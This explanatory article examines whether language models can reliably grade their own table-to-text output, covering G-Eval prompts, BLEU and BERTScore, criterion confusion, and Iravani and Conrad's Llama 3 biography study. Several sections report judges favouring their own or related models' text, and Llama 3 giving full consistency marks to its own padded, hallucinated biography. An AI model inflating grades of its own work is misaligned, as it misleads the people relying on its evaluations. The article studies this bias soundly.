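# Using a language model to grade its own table-to-text output: how reliable is self-evaluation?

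## What is table-to-text generation, and why would a model grade its own output?

Table-to-text generation is the task of writing prose that states or summarises what a table contains. The table may be a Wikipedia infobox, a set of election results or the specifications of a phone, and the output is usually a sentence or a short paragraph. The task is part of data-to-text generation, which also covers graphs, records and time series. *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists game strategy, financial analysis and human resources among the applications of table-to-text generation. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive, can write this prose without special training, and people now also use them to grade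 it. A model used for grading is called an LLM judge, and grading by the same model that wrote the text is called self-evaluation.

### From cells to a sentence

Here is a simplified infobox about a musician. It comes from WikiBio, a collection of about 700,000 Wikipedia infoboxes, each paired with the opening of its article.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Birth name | Michael Dahlquist |
| Born | December 22, 1965, Seattle |
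| Died | July 14, 2005, Skokie |
| Occupation | Drummer |

A language model takes in a single sequence of text, so a table has to be flattened into text first. *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation* (Iravani and Conrad, 2024) uses a common method, which puts each row on its own line and separates the cells with vertical bars.

```
Property | Value |
Birth name | Michael Dahlquist |
Born | December 22, 1965, Seattle |
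Died | July 14, 2005, Skokie |
Occupation | Drummer |
```

A system might turn this table into the sentence "Michael Dahlquist (1965–2005) was a drummer from Seattle." The table's cells support every part of that sentence, so it is faithful to the table. If the system added that he toured Europe, that would be a hallucination, meaning a statement the table does not support, even if he really had toured Europe.

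Wide tables are harder than two-column ones because the model has to infer each value's column from its position between the bars. Cells that span several rows also have no natural place in the flattened version. Other formats are used too. The training data for *OpeNLGauge* (2025), an evaluation metric built on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), mixes JSON, comma-separated rows and tables with markup, because a judge may be given any of them.

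Table size matters as well. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of over 120,000 Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions. The median table has 87 cells, and the median description uses three of them. In ToTTo, human annotators highlight the relevant cells in advance. In other versions of the task, the system chooses the cells itself, and sometimes it has to calculate. For example, one table in Zhao and colleagues' data lists golf victories by country, and a sentence written from it says that England has two more individual wins than South Africa, a difference that isn't in any cell.

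The prompt, the text given to the model, can contain an instruction alone or an instruction with worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, set out the usual terms. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction. A one-shot prompt, which Iravani and Conrad call single-shot, adds one example of an input with a good output. A few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 for Brown and colleagues and three for Iravani and Conrad. The examples are extra text before the question and don't change the model's parameters. They help because instructions leave a lot unspecified. Brown and colleagues point out that a request for a table of 200-metre world records does not specify what the table should look like. In table-to-text generation, an example can show how long the text should be, what tone to use, and what to do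 when the table has very little in it.

### Grading against people and against references

The obvious way to grade the result is to ask people. Zhao and colleagues had raters score single sentences for fluency, from 1 to 5, and for faithfulness to the table, 0 or 1. Sentences from Vicuna, an open model prompted with two examples, averaged 4.69 for fluency and 0.71 for faithfulness, so roughly three in ten were unfaithful to their table. LoFT, an older, specially trained system, scored lower on fluency (4.42) but higher on faithfulness (0.81).

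Human evaluation is slow and expensive, though. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) collected 8,800 comparisons of sentence pairs from around 500 crowd workers to rank 16 models on WikiBio. That is too much work to repeat every time someone rewords a prompt.

The cheap substitute for human evaluation has been a reference-based metric, which compares the output with a text that a human wrote for the same table. The best known is BLEU, which counts the words and short word sequences that the output shares with the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. It does not measure meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad", which shares two consecutive words with the reference,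 higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", which shares one.

The metric BERTScore represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. An existing language model computes the embedding from the word and its context. Words used in similar ways get similar embeddings, so "imported" can count as a near match for "foreign". BERTScore pairs each word of the output with the most similar word of the reference and averages the similarities to get a precision. It then pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the output and averages those similarities to get a recall. The final score combines the two.

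Both metrics assume that the reference is what a good system ought to have written. For tables that assumption often fails. The Wikipedia article on Dahlquist says that he drummed in the Seattle band Silkworm, and the infobox does not mention Silkworm. Dhingra and colleagues scored three made-up outputs against the article's sentence. All three open with his name and dates and differ only in how they end:

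| Ending of the sentence | BLEU | Supported by the table? |
|---|---|---|
| was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | No |
| was a drummer | 0.71 | Yes |
| was a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | Yes |

The false sentence scores higher because it has the same structure as the reference. BERTScore also compares the output only with the reference, so it cannot check the output against the table either.

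This is common. Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% of the WikiBio references they checked contain information missing from the table. Their crowd workers, told to penalize unsupported additions even when true, on the whole preferred the best model's output to the references. When Parikh and colleagues had annotators cut everything the table didn't support from Wikipedia sentences, 85.3% of the sentences changed, and the average length fell from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens (words or pieces of words). One remedy is PARENT, a metric from Dhingra and colleagues that checks the output against the table as well as the reference. Its scores agree with human judgments much better than BLEU's do, but it still needs a reference.

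A metric's agreement with people is usually measured as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, and 0 when they show no such tendency. System-level agreement averages each system's scores across all the tables and correlates those averages with the human ones, which shows how well the metric can be used to tell which system is better overall. Text-level agreement correlates the scores of individual texts, which shows how well the metric can be used to pick out a bad paragraph.

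*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides text-level correlation into three kinds: pooling every text, comparing different systems on the same table, and comparing one system's texts across tables. These three and system-level correlation can each be calculated with three common formulas, which makes twelve measures. On a standard summarisation dataset, no two of the twelve ranked the tested metrics in exactly the same order, so readers learn rather little from a claim that a metric "correlates with human judgment" if the measure isn't specified.

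BLEU's agreement with people can differ widely between whole systems and individual sentences. On WikiBio, its system-level correlation with human judgments was 0.55 across four very different kinds of system and 0.41 across thirteen settings of a single model. On individual pairs of sentences, it matched the crowd worker's preference 55.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some of the disagreement is noise in the human choices, since only one worker judged each pair, but PARENT reached only about 60% on the same pairs.

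### When there is no reference

Many real uses of table-to-text generation have no reference texts, not even bad ones, to compare the output with. Iravani and Conrad wanted short biographies of mathematicians from the database of the Mathematical Research Data Initiative (MaRDI), where a profile may hold little more than a first name, a university and the word "researcher". They generated the biographies because nobody had written any for these people. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) uses public data feeds without reference texts, covering weather, ice hockey games, phone specifications, health charts and Wikidata entries. Writing a reference by hand for every new forecast would defeat the purpose of generating the text automatically.

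An LLM judge gets around this because it can compare the text with the table directly. The most convenient judge is usually the model that wrote the text, since it is already running, costs little extra, and doesn't require sending the data elsewhere. Iravani and Conrad chose open models that run on local machines partly for privacy and cost, and sending every table to an outside company for grading would have defeated that purpose. So they used one of the two models they were testing, Meta's Llama 3, to score each biography for relevance, fluency, consistency and coherence. Its scores barely changed where Iravani and Conrad, reading the biographies themselves, saw clear improvement.

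### Own text, a relative's text, a stranger's text

People use "self-evaluation" loosely, and evidence about one arrangement often turns up in arguments about another. It matters who wrote the text.

In the strict case, the same model writes and judges the text. In the second case, the judge and the writer are different models from the same family, such as two sizes of Llama or two generations of GPT, which tend to share training data and design. In the third, the two models are unrelated. One study can include more than one of these cases. Iravani and Conrad had Llama 3 grade its own biographies and those of Phi-3, a smaller Microsoft model, so only half of their scores are self-evaluation. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as their main judge. It was unrelated to most of the systems they compared, but one of them, GPT-4.1, was from the same family.

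Models from the judge's own family deserve a separate category because judges treat them differently. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families compare pairs of answers to general prompts, with no model judging its own text. Each family's answers did better with the judge from that family than with the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing judges on the same family's answers helps separate bias from quality, since a model that gives its own text high marks may simply have written good text. When the researchers instead compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi hardly at all, largely because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

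A judge's bias can also depend on how closely it is related to the writer. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured student models trained on text from the judge itself or a related model. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge had produced the training text, 8.9% when another model in the same series had, and 2.8% when a more distant member of the family had. These results are a reason to treat the cases separately, but they don't come from table-to-text tasks and don't provide an estimate of how much Llama 3 overrates its own biographies.

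### Too high, or not moving?

Suppose people give three texts the marks 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 4, 4.5 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every mark from the model is too high, and its marks span only one point where the human marks span two. Another model that gives all three texts a 3 would match the human average exactly but be useless for telling the texts apart.

A model's grades can be too high on average, and they can also fail to rise and fall with quality. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, reports these problems separately for two small judges that graded 300 answers from an old, weak model on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B scored the answers 23 points higher than people did on average, and its scores had a correlation of 0.28 with theirs. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 9.5 points too high, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at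 0.34. Correcting LLaMA-3-8B's inflated scores would still have left it poor at identifying the better answers. Its scores were unreliable even though they were consistent, with exactly the same score three times in a row for 97.3% of the answers.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, put both questions into one equation. Stripped of its terms for general leniency, family and criterion, it reads:

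judge's score = slope × human score + bonus if the text is the judge's own

The slope measures how closely the judge's scores follow quality, and the bonus measures self-preference, the extra credit the judge gives a text just for having written it. In their illustration, the slope is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.25, so the judge gives a text that people rate at 0.5 a score of 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

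Whether the bonus or the slope matters depends on what the scores are for. The bonus matters to someone comparing their model with a rival, because only one model's texts receive it. Someone comparing two prompts for the same model can mostly ignore the bonus and focus on the slope, because both sets of texts get the same bonus and it cancels out. Iravani and Conrad were in this position when they compared zero-shot with few-shot biographies. However, if the bonus raises both good and mediocre texts to the top mark, the scores no longer show the difference between them.

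## How does a model turn a table and a text into four scores?

The best-known method is *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which a team at Microsoft built to grade news summaries and which Iravani and Conrad later adapted for Llama 3. The judge model gets no reference text and no special training. It reads an instruction, the source and the text to be graded, then fills in a number. Getting four scores takes four runs, each with a different prompt.

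### One criterion, one number

Each prompt starts with a description of the task and a definition of one criterion, both written by a person. Next comes the line "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continues from there with a short numbered list of what a grader should do. That list then stays in the prompt for every text. Last come the source, the text and a form with one empty line. For the infobox about Michael Dahlquist, a finished prompt might look like this:

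```
You will see a table and a sentence written from it.
Rate the sentence on one criterion.

Consistency (1-5): the table supports every statement.

The model first reads the table and notes its main facts. It then looks for statements in the text that the table does not support, and gives a mark from 1 to 5.

Table: Birth name | Michael Dahlquist | ...
Sentence: Michael Dahlquist (1965–2005) was a drummer from Seattle.

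Consistency:
```

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability. At the empty line it therefore produces a probability for each mark, and G-Eval uses all of them. If the possible marks are s₁ to sₙ and p(sᵢ) is the probability of mark sᵢ, then

score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

Suppose that, for one sentence, the model gives the mark 5 a probability of 0.7, the mark 4 a probability of 0.2 and the mark 3 a probability of 0.1. The score is the weighted average, 3.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 4.6. If another sentence gets 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the same marks, its score is 4.3. Taking only the most likely mark would give both sentences a 5. Liu and colleagues added the averaging because many texts tied without it. One mark often dominated, and the models rarely gave decimals even when asked for them.

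GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled its answer 20 times and used the frequencies. Fourteen 5s, four 4s and two 3s would also give 4.6. Averaging can only show differences that are already in the probabilities. A judge that puts 99% of its probability on 5 for every text will score them all between 4.96 and 4.99.

### Three scales out of five and one out of three

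The original prompts define the criteria as follows.

| Criterion | Definition | What loses marks | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | "selection of important content from the source" | Redundant or excess information | 1–5 |
| Consistency | "the factual alignment between the summary and the summarized source" | Statements the source does not support | 1–5 |
| Coherence | "the collective quality of all sentences" | A heap of related facts with no structure | 1–5 |
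| Fluency | Quality of "grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice, and sentence structure" | Errors that make the text unnatural or hard to follow | 1–3 |

The G-Eval paper describes scores from 1 to 5 for every criterion. However, Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, pointed out that the released fluency prompt stops at 3, although the human raters used for comparison had scored from 1 to 5. Microsoft's developer guide, *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts*, also gives the fluency scale as 1 to 3. OpenAI's *How to evaluate a summarization task* (2023) describes scores from 1 to 5 in its explanation but uses the 1–3 fluency prompt in its code.

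A fluency score of 2.8 from the original prompt is very good, because the scale runs from 1 to 3. It is equivalent to 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, but would look mediocre if read as a mark out of 5. The fluency prompt in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) has five levels instead, so a fluency score means little unless the reader knows which scale the prompt used.

A three-level scale is also coarse. The top level covers texts with "few or no errors", so a flawless text and a slightly faulty one get the same score. In OpenAI's worked example, GPT-4 gave 3 out of 3 to a summary that begins "OpenAI aims to AGI benefits all humanity". The other three prompts don't describe their levels at all, so the model scores consistency, for example, without a definition of what separates a 3 from a 4.

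### How well it worked in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval mainly on SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, which people had rated on the same four criteria. They compared G-Eval's scores with the human ratings using Spearman correlation, which measures only how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. They calculated this at the text level, among the summaries of each article, and then averaged over the articles. The average correlation over the four criteria was 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4, 0.474 for UniEval (an evaluator trained for the purpose), 0.401 for G-Eval with GPT-3.5, and 0.225 for BERTScore.

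That was the best result at the time, but the exact figure is uncertain. The paper lists 0.582 for coherence, 0.547 for relevance, 0.507 for consistency and 0.506 for fluency, which average 0.536. Chiang and Lee recalculated the correlations from the GPT-4 answers and code that Liu and colleagues had released, and got quite different numbers.

The more elaborate parts of the procedure also added little. The average was 0.500 without the model-written steps and 0.502 without the probabilities. Asking only for a mark from 1 to 5, with no definitions or steps, gave 0.479. When Chiang and Lee tried the steps with ChatGPT, agreement with people rose for three criteria and fell for fluency. They noted that the steps often just paraphrase the definition.

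The choice of model mattered more, especially for factual errors. On a separate benchmark of hallucinations in news summaries, GPT-4's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.611 with human judgments and GPT-3.5's had 0.461. Current models are far stronger than either, but people who run a model locally to grade its own output often use a small one.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the judge favours text written by a model. They used news articles that each had one summary by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, and people had already judged which was better. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries a higher average score whether people preferred those summaries, saw no difference, or preferred the human ones. The gaps were small, with all the averages between 3.75 and 4. People had also barely agreed with each other about these pairs (0.07 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is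 perfect agreement), so their preferences are a weak standard for assessing GPT-4. Liu and colleagues suggested that a model may apply the same criteria when it writes and when it grades, but they called the test preliminary. The test also had one GPT model grade another, so it did not strictly measure self-evaluation.

### The same prompts applied to tables

To use G-Eval on tables, one can replace "news article" with "table" and "summary" with "description" and keep the rest of the prompt. But even mild rewording affects the results. After Microsoft made the prompts less specific to news and improved the code that reads the scores, the average correlation on SummEval hardly changed, at 0.516, but coherence fell from 0.582 to 0.514 and relevance from 0.547 to 0.490, while the other two criteria improved. Switching to tables also changes what the criteria mean.

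Fluency carries over best, because a grader can judge it without looking at the source.

Checking consistency is a different task when the source is a table. The sentence "Michael Dahlquist (1965–2005) was a drummer from Seattle" makes five claims: a name, two years, an occupation and a place. The judge has to find the cell behind each one and check that it sits in the right row. If "Seattle" were changed to "Skokie", every word would still have a match in the table, but the sentence would be wrong because Skokie is where he died. In a wide table, the judge also has to find the right column. For a claim like the golf comparison between England and South Africa, it must find two numbers and subtract. The steps in G-Eval's consistency prompt cover none of this, since they amount to finding the main facts, looking for unsupported ones and giving a score.

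Under the definition of consistency, a statement that is missing from the source should lose marks even if it is true. A sentence saying that Dahlquist played in Silkworm should therefore lose marks, but it is unclear how many. If one claim in five is wrong, a grader could defend a 4 because most of the sentence is right, or a 1 because it misinforms the reader.

Scoring relevance makes sense only if some content matters more than the rest. A news article usually makes its main point obvious, but a table gives every cell the same prominence. A ToTTo description typically uses only a few cells, and the right ones depend on the description's purpose. If annotators have highlighted the cells in advance, the judge needs to see the highlighting, and relevance then means covering those cells and leaving out the others. The sparsest MaRDI profiles leave nothing to select, so a description can score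 badly on relevance only by omitting one of the few facts or by padding.

Coherence is the least suitable of the four criteria for a one-sentence description. G-Eval took its definition from the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarisation evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That definition requires a summary to "build from sentence to sentence", which a single sentence cannot do. The NIST organisers concluded in 2001 that coherence, as defined, "made little sense for very short summaries". A judge that still has to score coherence can give every text a 5 or score some other quality instead. G-Eval's steps encourage the second, because one of the coherence checks is whether the summary covers the article's main points, which is a test of relevance.

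### Marks that move together

The four scores are only useful if each measures something different. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested this by damaging good texts in one respect at a time. They started with 1,000 texts, of which 300 came from WebNLG, a data-to-text collection used here for table-to-text generation, and the rest were summaries and paraphrases. They made 18 edited versions of each text, mostly with GPT-4, and had 40 people check on a sample which criteria each edit should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored every version on one criterion at a time. The originals scored around 5, and the table shows how far the average score fell after five of the edits. Faithfulness here is close to G-Eval's consistency, and informativeness is the closest match to relevance.

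| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| A fact that contradicts the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 2.52 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| An unsupported sentence added | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Contradicting a fact in the table lowered a text's fluency score by nearly three points, even though the grammar was intact. Scrambling sentences barely changed the coherence score, and removing some barely changed the informativeness score. So four low scores may all result from a description getting one cell badly wrong.

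The last row is the most worrying for table-to-text generation, where unsupported additions are a typical fault. Adding a sentence with no basis in the source lowered the faithfulness score by only 0.19, but it lowered the score by 1.01 when the criterion was "non-hallucination". G-Eval's consistency prompt does mention hallucinated facts, which may help, but scores seem to depend a good deal on the name of the criterion.

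Hu and colleagues varied the length of the criteria's definitions, but GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same each time. Explicitly telling it to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing damage to the text but worse at keeping its scores on unrelated criteria unchanged. The pattern held across all the kinds of text they tested, including data-to-text.

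Requesting all four marks in one answer adds another problem, because the model generates each mark with the earlier ones in its context. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, did this with GPT-4 on SummEval. Its coherence and consistency marks had a correlation of 0.979, against 0.315 for the human marks, so the second mark added almost nothing to the first. They also changed the position of coherence in the list, using GPT-3.5. Its agreement with people was 0.400 when coherence came first and 0.359 when it came third. G-Eval avoids this problem by using separate prompts, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges mark one criterion at a time for the same reason. However, Hu and colleagues' judges also marked criteria separately and still mixed them up.

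Some overlap between scores is legitimate, since careful writers tend to get several things right at once. People also let a general impression affect their marks for particular qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared this effect in models and people marking school essays. It measured how strongly a rater's marks for different traits were still correlated after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and rater severity. The models often looked worse in a first comparison, which used different traits for models and people, but the result reversed when the traits were the same. On one set of essays the median correlation was then 0.19 for the models, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and on the other it was 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59. No model showed a stronger halo effect than the worse of the two people. The essays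 had no source table to check, so the comparison doesn't cover the case in which Hu and colleagues found the most spill-over, where a single false fact lowers the marks for everything else.

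## Did Llama 3's scores notice when its biographies improved?

Iravani and Conrad concluded that Llama 3's scores did not reflect the improvement in its biographies. They found that Llama 3 invented much less when its prompt contained good examples, but the scores it gave its own biographies hardly changed. One short biography clearly supports this conclusion, but the averages are harder to interpret. In one table, a score does rise when it should, though that may be a misprint.

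### Two writers and one judge

The study compared two open models, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Phi-3 (14 billion). Both wrote texts using zero-shot, single-shot and few-shot prompts. Llama 3 then graded both models' biographies on the G-Eval criteria, scoring relevance, consistency and coherence out of 5 and fluency out of 3.

On WikiBio, Iravani and Conrad could also use BLEU and BERTScore to compare each biography with the opening of the Wikipedia article. However, those articles may have been in the models' training data, and examples help less when a model has memorized the article. They thought this might be why examples helped Phi-3 so little, so they repeated the experiment on Wikipedia pages newer than the models.

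A model's memory can distort the metrics too. When Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT in 2019, they counted any match with the reference as correct, because a system was very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" if the table didn't mention it. That was reasonable for the models they tested, which had learned from WikiBio's training set. A large language model may have learned about the band from Wikipedia, and mentioning it would then raise the model's BLEU and BERTScore even though the table does not support the statement.

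The MaRDI profiles of mathematicians had no reference texts, so Iravani and Conrad could judge the generated biographies only by Llama 3's scores and their own reading. They also tested both models on ToTTo, but compared the three prompts there using only BLEU.

### A researcher called David

One of the MaRDI profiles is nearly empty. With the school's name translated from French, it reads:

| Property | Value |
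|---|---|
| Given name | David |
| Sex or gender | Male |
| Occupation | Researcher |
| Educated at | National School for Water and Environmental Engineering, Strasbourg |
| Instance of | Human |
| MaRDI profile type | MaRDI person profile |

This is enough information for one sentence, but Llama 3 wrote four with the zero-shot prompt. The first says that David is a researcher and names his school. The other three say that he has a successful career, has made significant contributions to his field, is respected by his peers and can tackle complex projects "with ease". With the single-shot prompt, Llama 3 wrote three sentences but still called the school prestigious and David "a respected expert".

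The few-shot version is one plain sentence saying that David is a researcher with a degree from the school. Even this is a slight overstatement, since people can attend a school without graduating, but it is easily the best of the three.

Iravani and Conrad think the few-shot prompt worked because one of its examples had missing information, which showed the model what to do with a sparse table. Phi-3 responded less to the examples. Its few-shot biography still gave David "an extensive background in environmental engineering", presumably a guess based on the school's name.

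Llama 3 gave its own three versions these marks:

| Prompt | Relevance (of 5) | Fluency (of 3) | Consistency (of 5) | Coherence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Single-shot | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Few-shot | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Under G-Eval's definitions, the zero-shot version should have lost marks for consistency, because the table doesn't support most of it, and for relevance, because most of it is padding, but it received full marks for both. Only the fluency score changed between versions, and it fell for the best version even though the grammar is fine.

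So Llama 3 can miss blatant hallucinations in its own writing. This example doesn't show how often that happens, because Iravani and Conrad chose it to illustrate the problem. Llama 3's zero-shot biographies averaged 4.436 out of 5 for consistency on MaRDI, so some lost marks. If all the marks were whole numbers, as they are for David, between 14% and 56% of the biographies scored below 5, depending on how many marks each one lost.

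### Flat marks, rising metrics

These are the averages for WikiBio:

| Writer and prompt | Relevance | Fluency (of 3) | Consistency | Coherence | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, zero-shot | 4.996 | 2.926 | 4.998 | 4.961 | 0.401 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3, single-shot | 4.984 | 2.972 | 4.990 | 4.970 | 0.411 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3, few-shot | 4.982 | 2.968 | 4.982 | 4.959 | 0.422 | 0.606 |
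| Phi-3, zero-shot | 4.917 | 2.469 | 4.817 | 4.945 | 0.470 | 0.571 |
| Phi-3, single-shot | 4.702 | 2.432 | 4.568 | 4.622 | 0.407 | 0.587 |
| Phi-3, few-shot | 4.649 | 2.603 | 4.534 | 4.728 | 0.356 | 0.566 |

Llama 3's biographies came closer to the references with each step, as BERTScore rose from 0.573 to 0.606. The marks Llama 3 gave them for relevance and consistency fell by less than 0.02. With whole-number marks, at least 98% of the biographies from each prompt must have received a 5 on each criterion.

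Iravani and Conrad concluded from this and the MaRDI results that self-evaluation is not sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences and is not yet reliable for table-to-text generation. They suggested this could be because the model favours its own text or fails to connect the text with the table.

On WikiBio, though, the flat marks may have been correct. Examples show the model what a good biography looks like, so its output can move closer to the reference in style and length, and score higher on BERTScore, without becoming more accurate. If Llama 3's zero-shot biographies were already faithful to their infoboxes, their consistency marks should not have risen. Iravani and Conrad don't report how many errors the biographies contained, so we can't tell from their data whether this was the case.

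Fluency scores, where style should matter most, did improve. Llama 3 deducted 7.4 marks per hundred zero-shot biographies, 2.8 per hundred single-shot ones and 3.2 per hundred few-shot ones.

### BERTScore as a substitute for people

Iravani and Conrad compared the marks with BERTScore because they thought it agreed well with human judgment. The G-Eval paper gives reason to doubt that. Liu and colleagues found that BERTScore's correlation with human ratings of consistency on SummEval was only 0.110, against 0.507 for G-Eval with GPT-4. On the benchmark they used for hallucinations in news summaries, BERTScore's correlation with human judgments was 0.505 for one set of summaries and 0.008 for another set that reworded the articles more freely. A judge that scored consistency perfectly could therefore easily disagree with BERTScore.

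BERTScore has a similar weakness with tables. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) had a model write 175 correct and 175 incorrect answers to questions about tables. To get the incorrect ones, they replaced the value in the relevant cell with another from the same column. The BERTScores of the two groups overlapped so much that the metric could not separate them.

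Wolff and Hulsebos also give an example about Dawson City, Canada, which has a population of 1,375. An answer with the right number got a BERTScore of 0.83, and one that put the population at 45,000 got 0.81. They were comparing full sentences with very short reference answers, which is harder for BERTScore than comparing two biographies. But a biography with one wrong date also shares nearly all its words with the correct version.

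Iravani and Conrad also drew heat maps of the correlations between all the marks and metrics, one for each model on WikiBio and on the newer Wikipedia pages. They found no consistent relationship between the marks and BERTScore. They describe the correlations as comparisons across prompting strategies, of which there were only three. If they calculated them from each strategy's averages, each correlation is based on three data points.

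A correlation based on only three points can be large and mean nothing. For Llama 3's biographies on WikiBio, average relevance tended to fall as BERTScore rose, with a correlation of −0.95, but the three relevance averages span only 0.014.

### Sixteen or so biographies

The results for the newer Wikipedia pages look similar. Llama 3's BERTScore rose from 0.542 with the zero-shot prompt to 0.552 and then 0.577, while its relevance marks were 5.000, 4.94 and 5.000.

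Iravani and Conrad report a larger improvement on the newer pages than on WikiBio, and take this as a sign that the models had seen the WikiBio articles before. Llama 3's BLEU did improve more on the newer pages, rising by 0.072 from zero-shot to few-shot, compared with 0.021 on WikiBio. But its BERTScore rose by about the same amount on both, 0.035 and 0.033. They write that few-shot prompting generally did best for both models on the newer pages, yet Phi-3's single-shot biographies had the highest BLEU and BERTScore of its three sets.

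The averages for these pages probably come from very few biographies. When a judge gives whole-number marks to 16 texts, the average must be a multiple of 1/16, or 0.0625. The averages for Llama 3's zero-shot and single-shot biographies all fit this pattern, including 2.875, 4.750 and 4.938. Phi-3's averages fit 16 biographies for the zero-shot prompt, 18 for single-shot and 17 for few-shot. These counts are inferences from the decimals, but they fit every average for these pages.

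If it is right, single texts explain most of the differences. Llama 3's average fluency mark for its own biographies rose in step with BERTScore, from 2.875 to 2.938 to 3.000, but only because it took off two marks, then one, then none. With the single-shot prompt, consistency fell to 4.750, a loss of four marks that one very bad biography could explain. The number of biographies also seems to differ between prompts, so the averages may not cover exactly the same pages.

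The decimals also suggest that Iravani and Conrad used Llama 3's marks directly, without weighting them by probability as G-Eval does to break ties. Whole-number marks can still separate texts when the difference is plain. In OpenAI's worked example, GPT-4 gave one summary 5 for coherence and a clumsier one 3. But if a model assigned a slightly lower probability to a 5 for the zero-shot biographies than for the few-shot ones, it would still give both a 5, and the difference would be lost. This could happen without favouritism or a misread table, but Iravani and Conrad don't discuss it.

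### The same judge on Phi-3's biographies

Llama 3's scores on WikiBio changed much more between zero-shot and few-shot when it graded Phi-3's biographies than when it graded its own. Phi-3's relevance score fell by 0.268, about 19 times the change for Llama 3's own text, and its consistency score fell by 0.283.

BLEU also fell, from 0.470 to 0.407 to 0.356, so the three prompts rank in the same order on relevance, consistency and BLEU. This is weak evidence of agreement, because three prompts have only six possible orders and the single-shot prompt ranks first on BERTScore. But Iravani and Conrad saw no improvement in Phi-3's WikiBio biographies when they added examples, and for ToTTo they suggest that several examples make the prompt too long for the smaller model to handle well. The falling marks are at least compatible with that. Their statement that the WikiBio marks "did not show any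 agreement" with the metrics is therefore too strong for Phi-3.

So Llama 3 does not give everything a 5. It scored Phi-3's WikiBio biographies lower than its own on every criterion and with every prompt. This could be because it favours its own text or because, as the larger model, it wrote better biographies. Without human scores, there is no way to tell which.

The MaRDI scores fit less well with the idea that Llama 3 favours its own text. Llama 3 scored Phi-3's zero-shot biographies higher than its own for relevance (4.900 against 4.827) and consistency (4.613 against 4.436). Even if the model did give its own text a fixed bonus, the bonus could hide an improvement only if it pushed both good and bad biographies up to the maximum score.

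### A real rise, or two swapped numbers?

MaRDI is the most important test, because there Iravani and Conrad saw the few-shot prompt greatly reduce Llama 3's hallucinations. These are the averages as printed:

| | Llama 3, zero-shot | Llama 3, single-shot | Llama 3, few-shot | Phi-3, zero-shot | Phi-3, single-shot | Phi-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.827 | 4.820 | 4.860 | 4.900 | 4.600 | 4.800 |
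| Fluency (of 3) | 3.000 | 2.973 | 2.747 | 2.980 | 2.943 | 2.947 |
| Consistency | 4.436 | 4.547 | **5.000** | 4.613 | 4.147 | 4.493 |
| Coherence | 5.000 | 4.947 | **4.527** | 4.980 | 4.886 | 4.927 |

Llama 3's consistency marks for its own biographies rise from 4.436 to 4.547 and then to a perfect 5.000. A useful self-evaluation should produce such a rise when hallucinations disappear. Phi-3 kept adding unsupported material, and its consistency marks did not rise overall. Taken at face value, the table contradicts the claim that self-evaluation failed to detect the improvement, at least for the criterion that matters most here. Yet Iravani and Conrad describe the differences between prompts in this table as relatively small.

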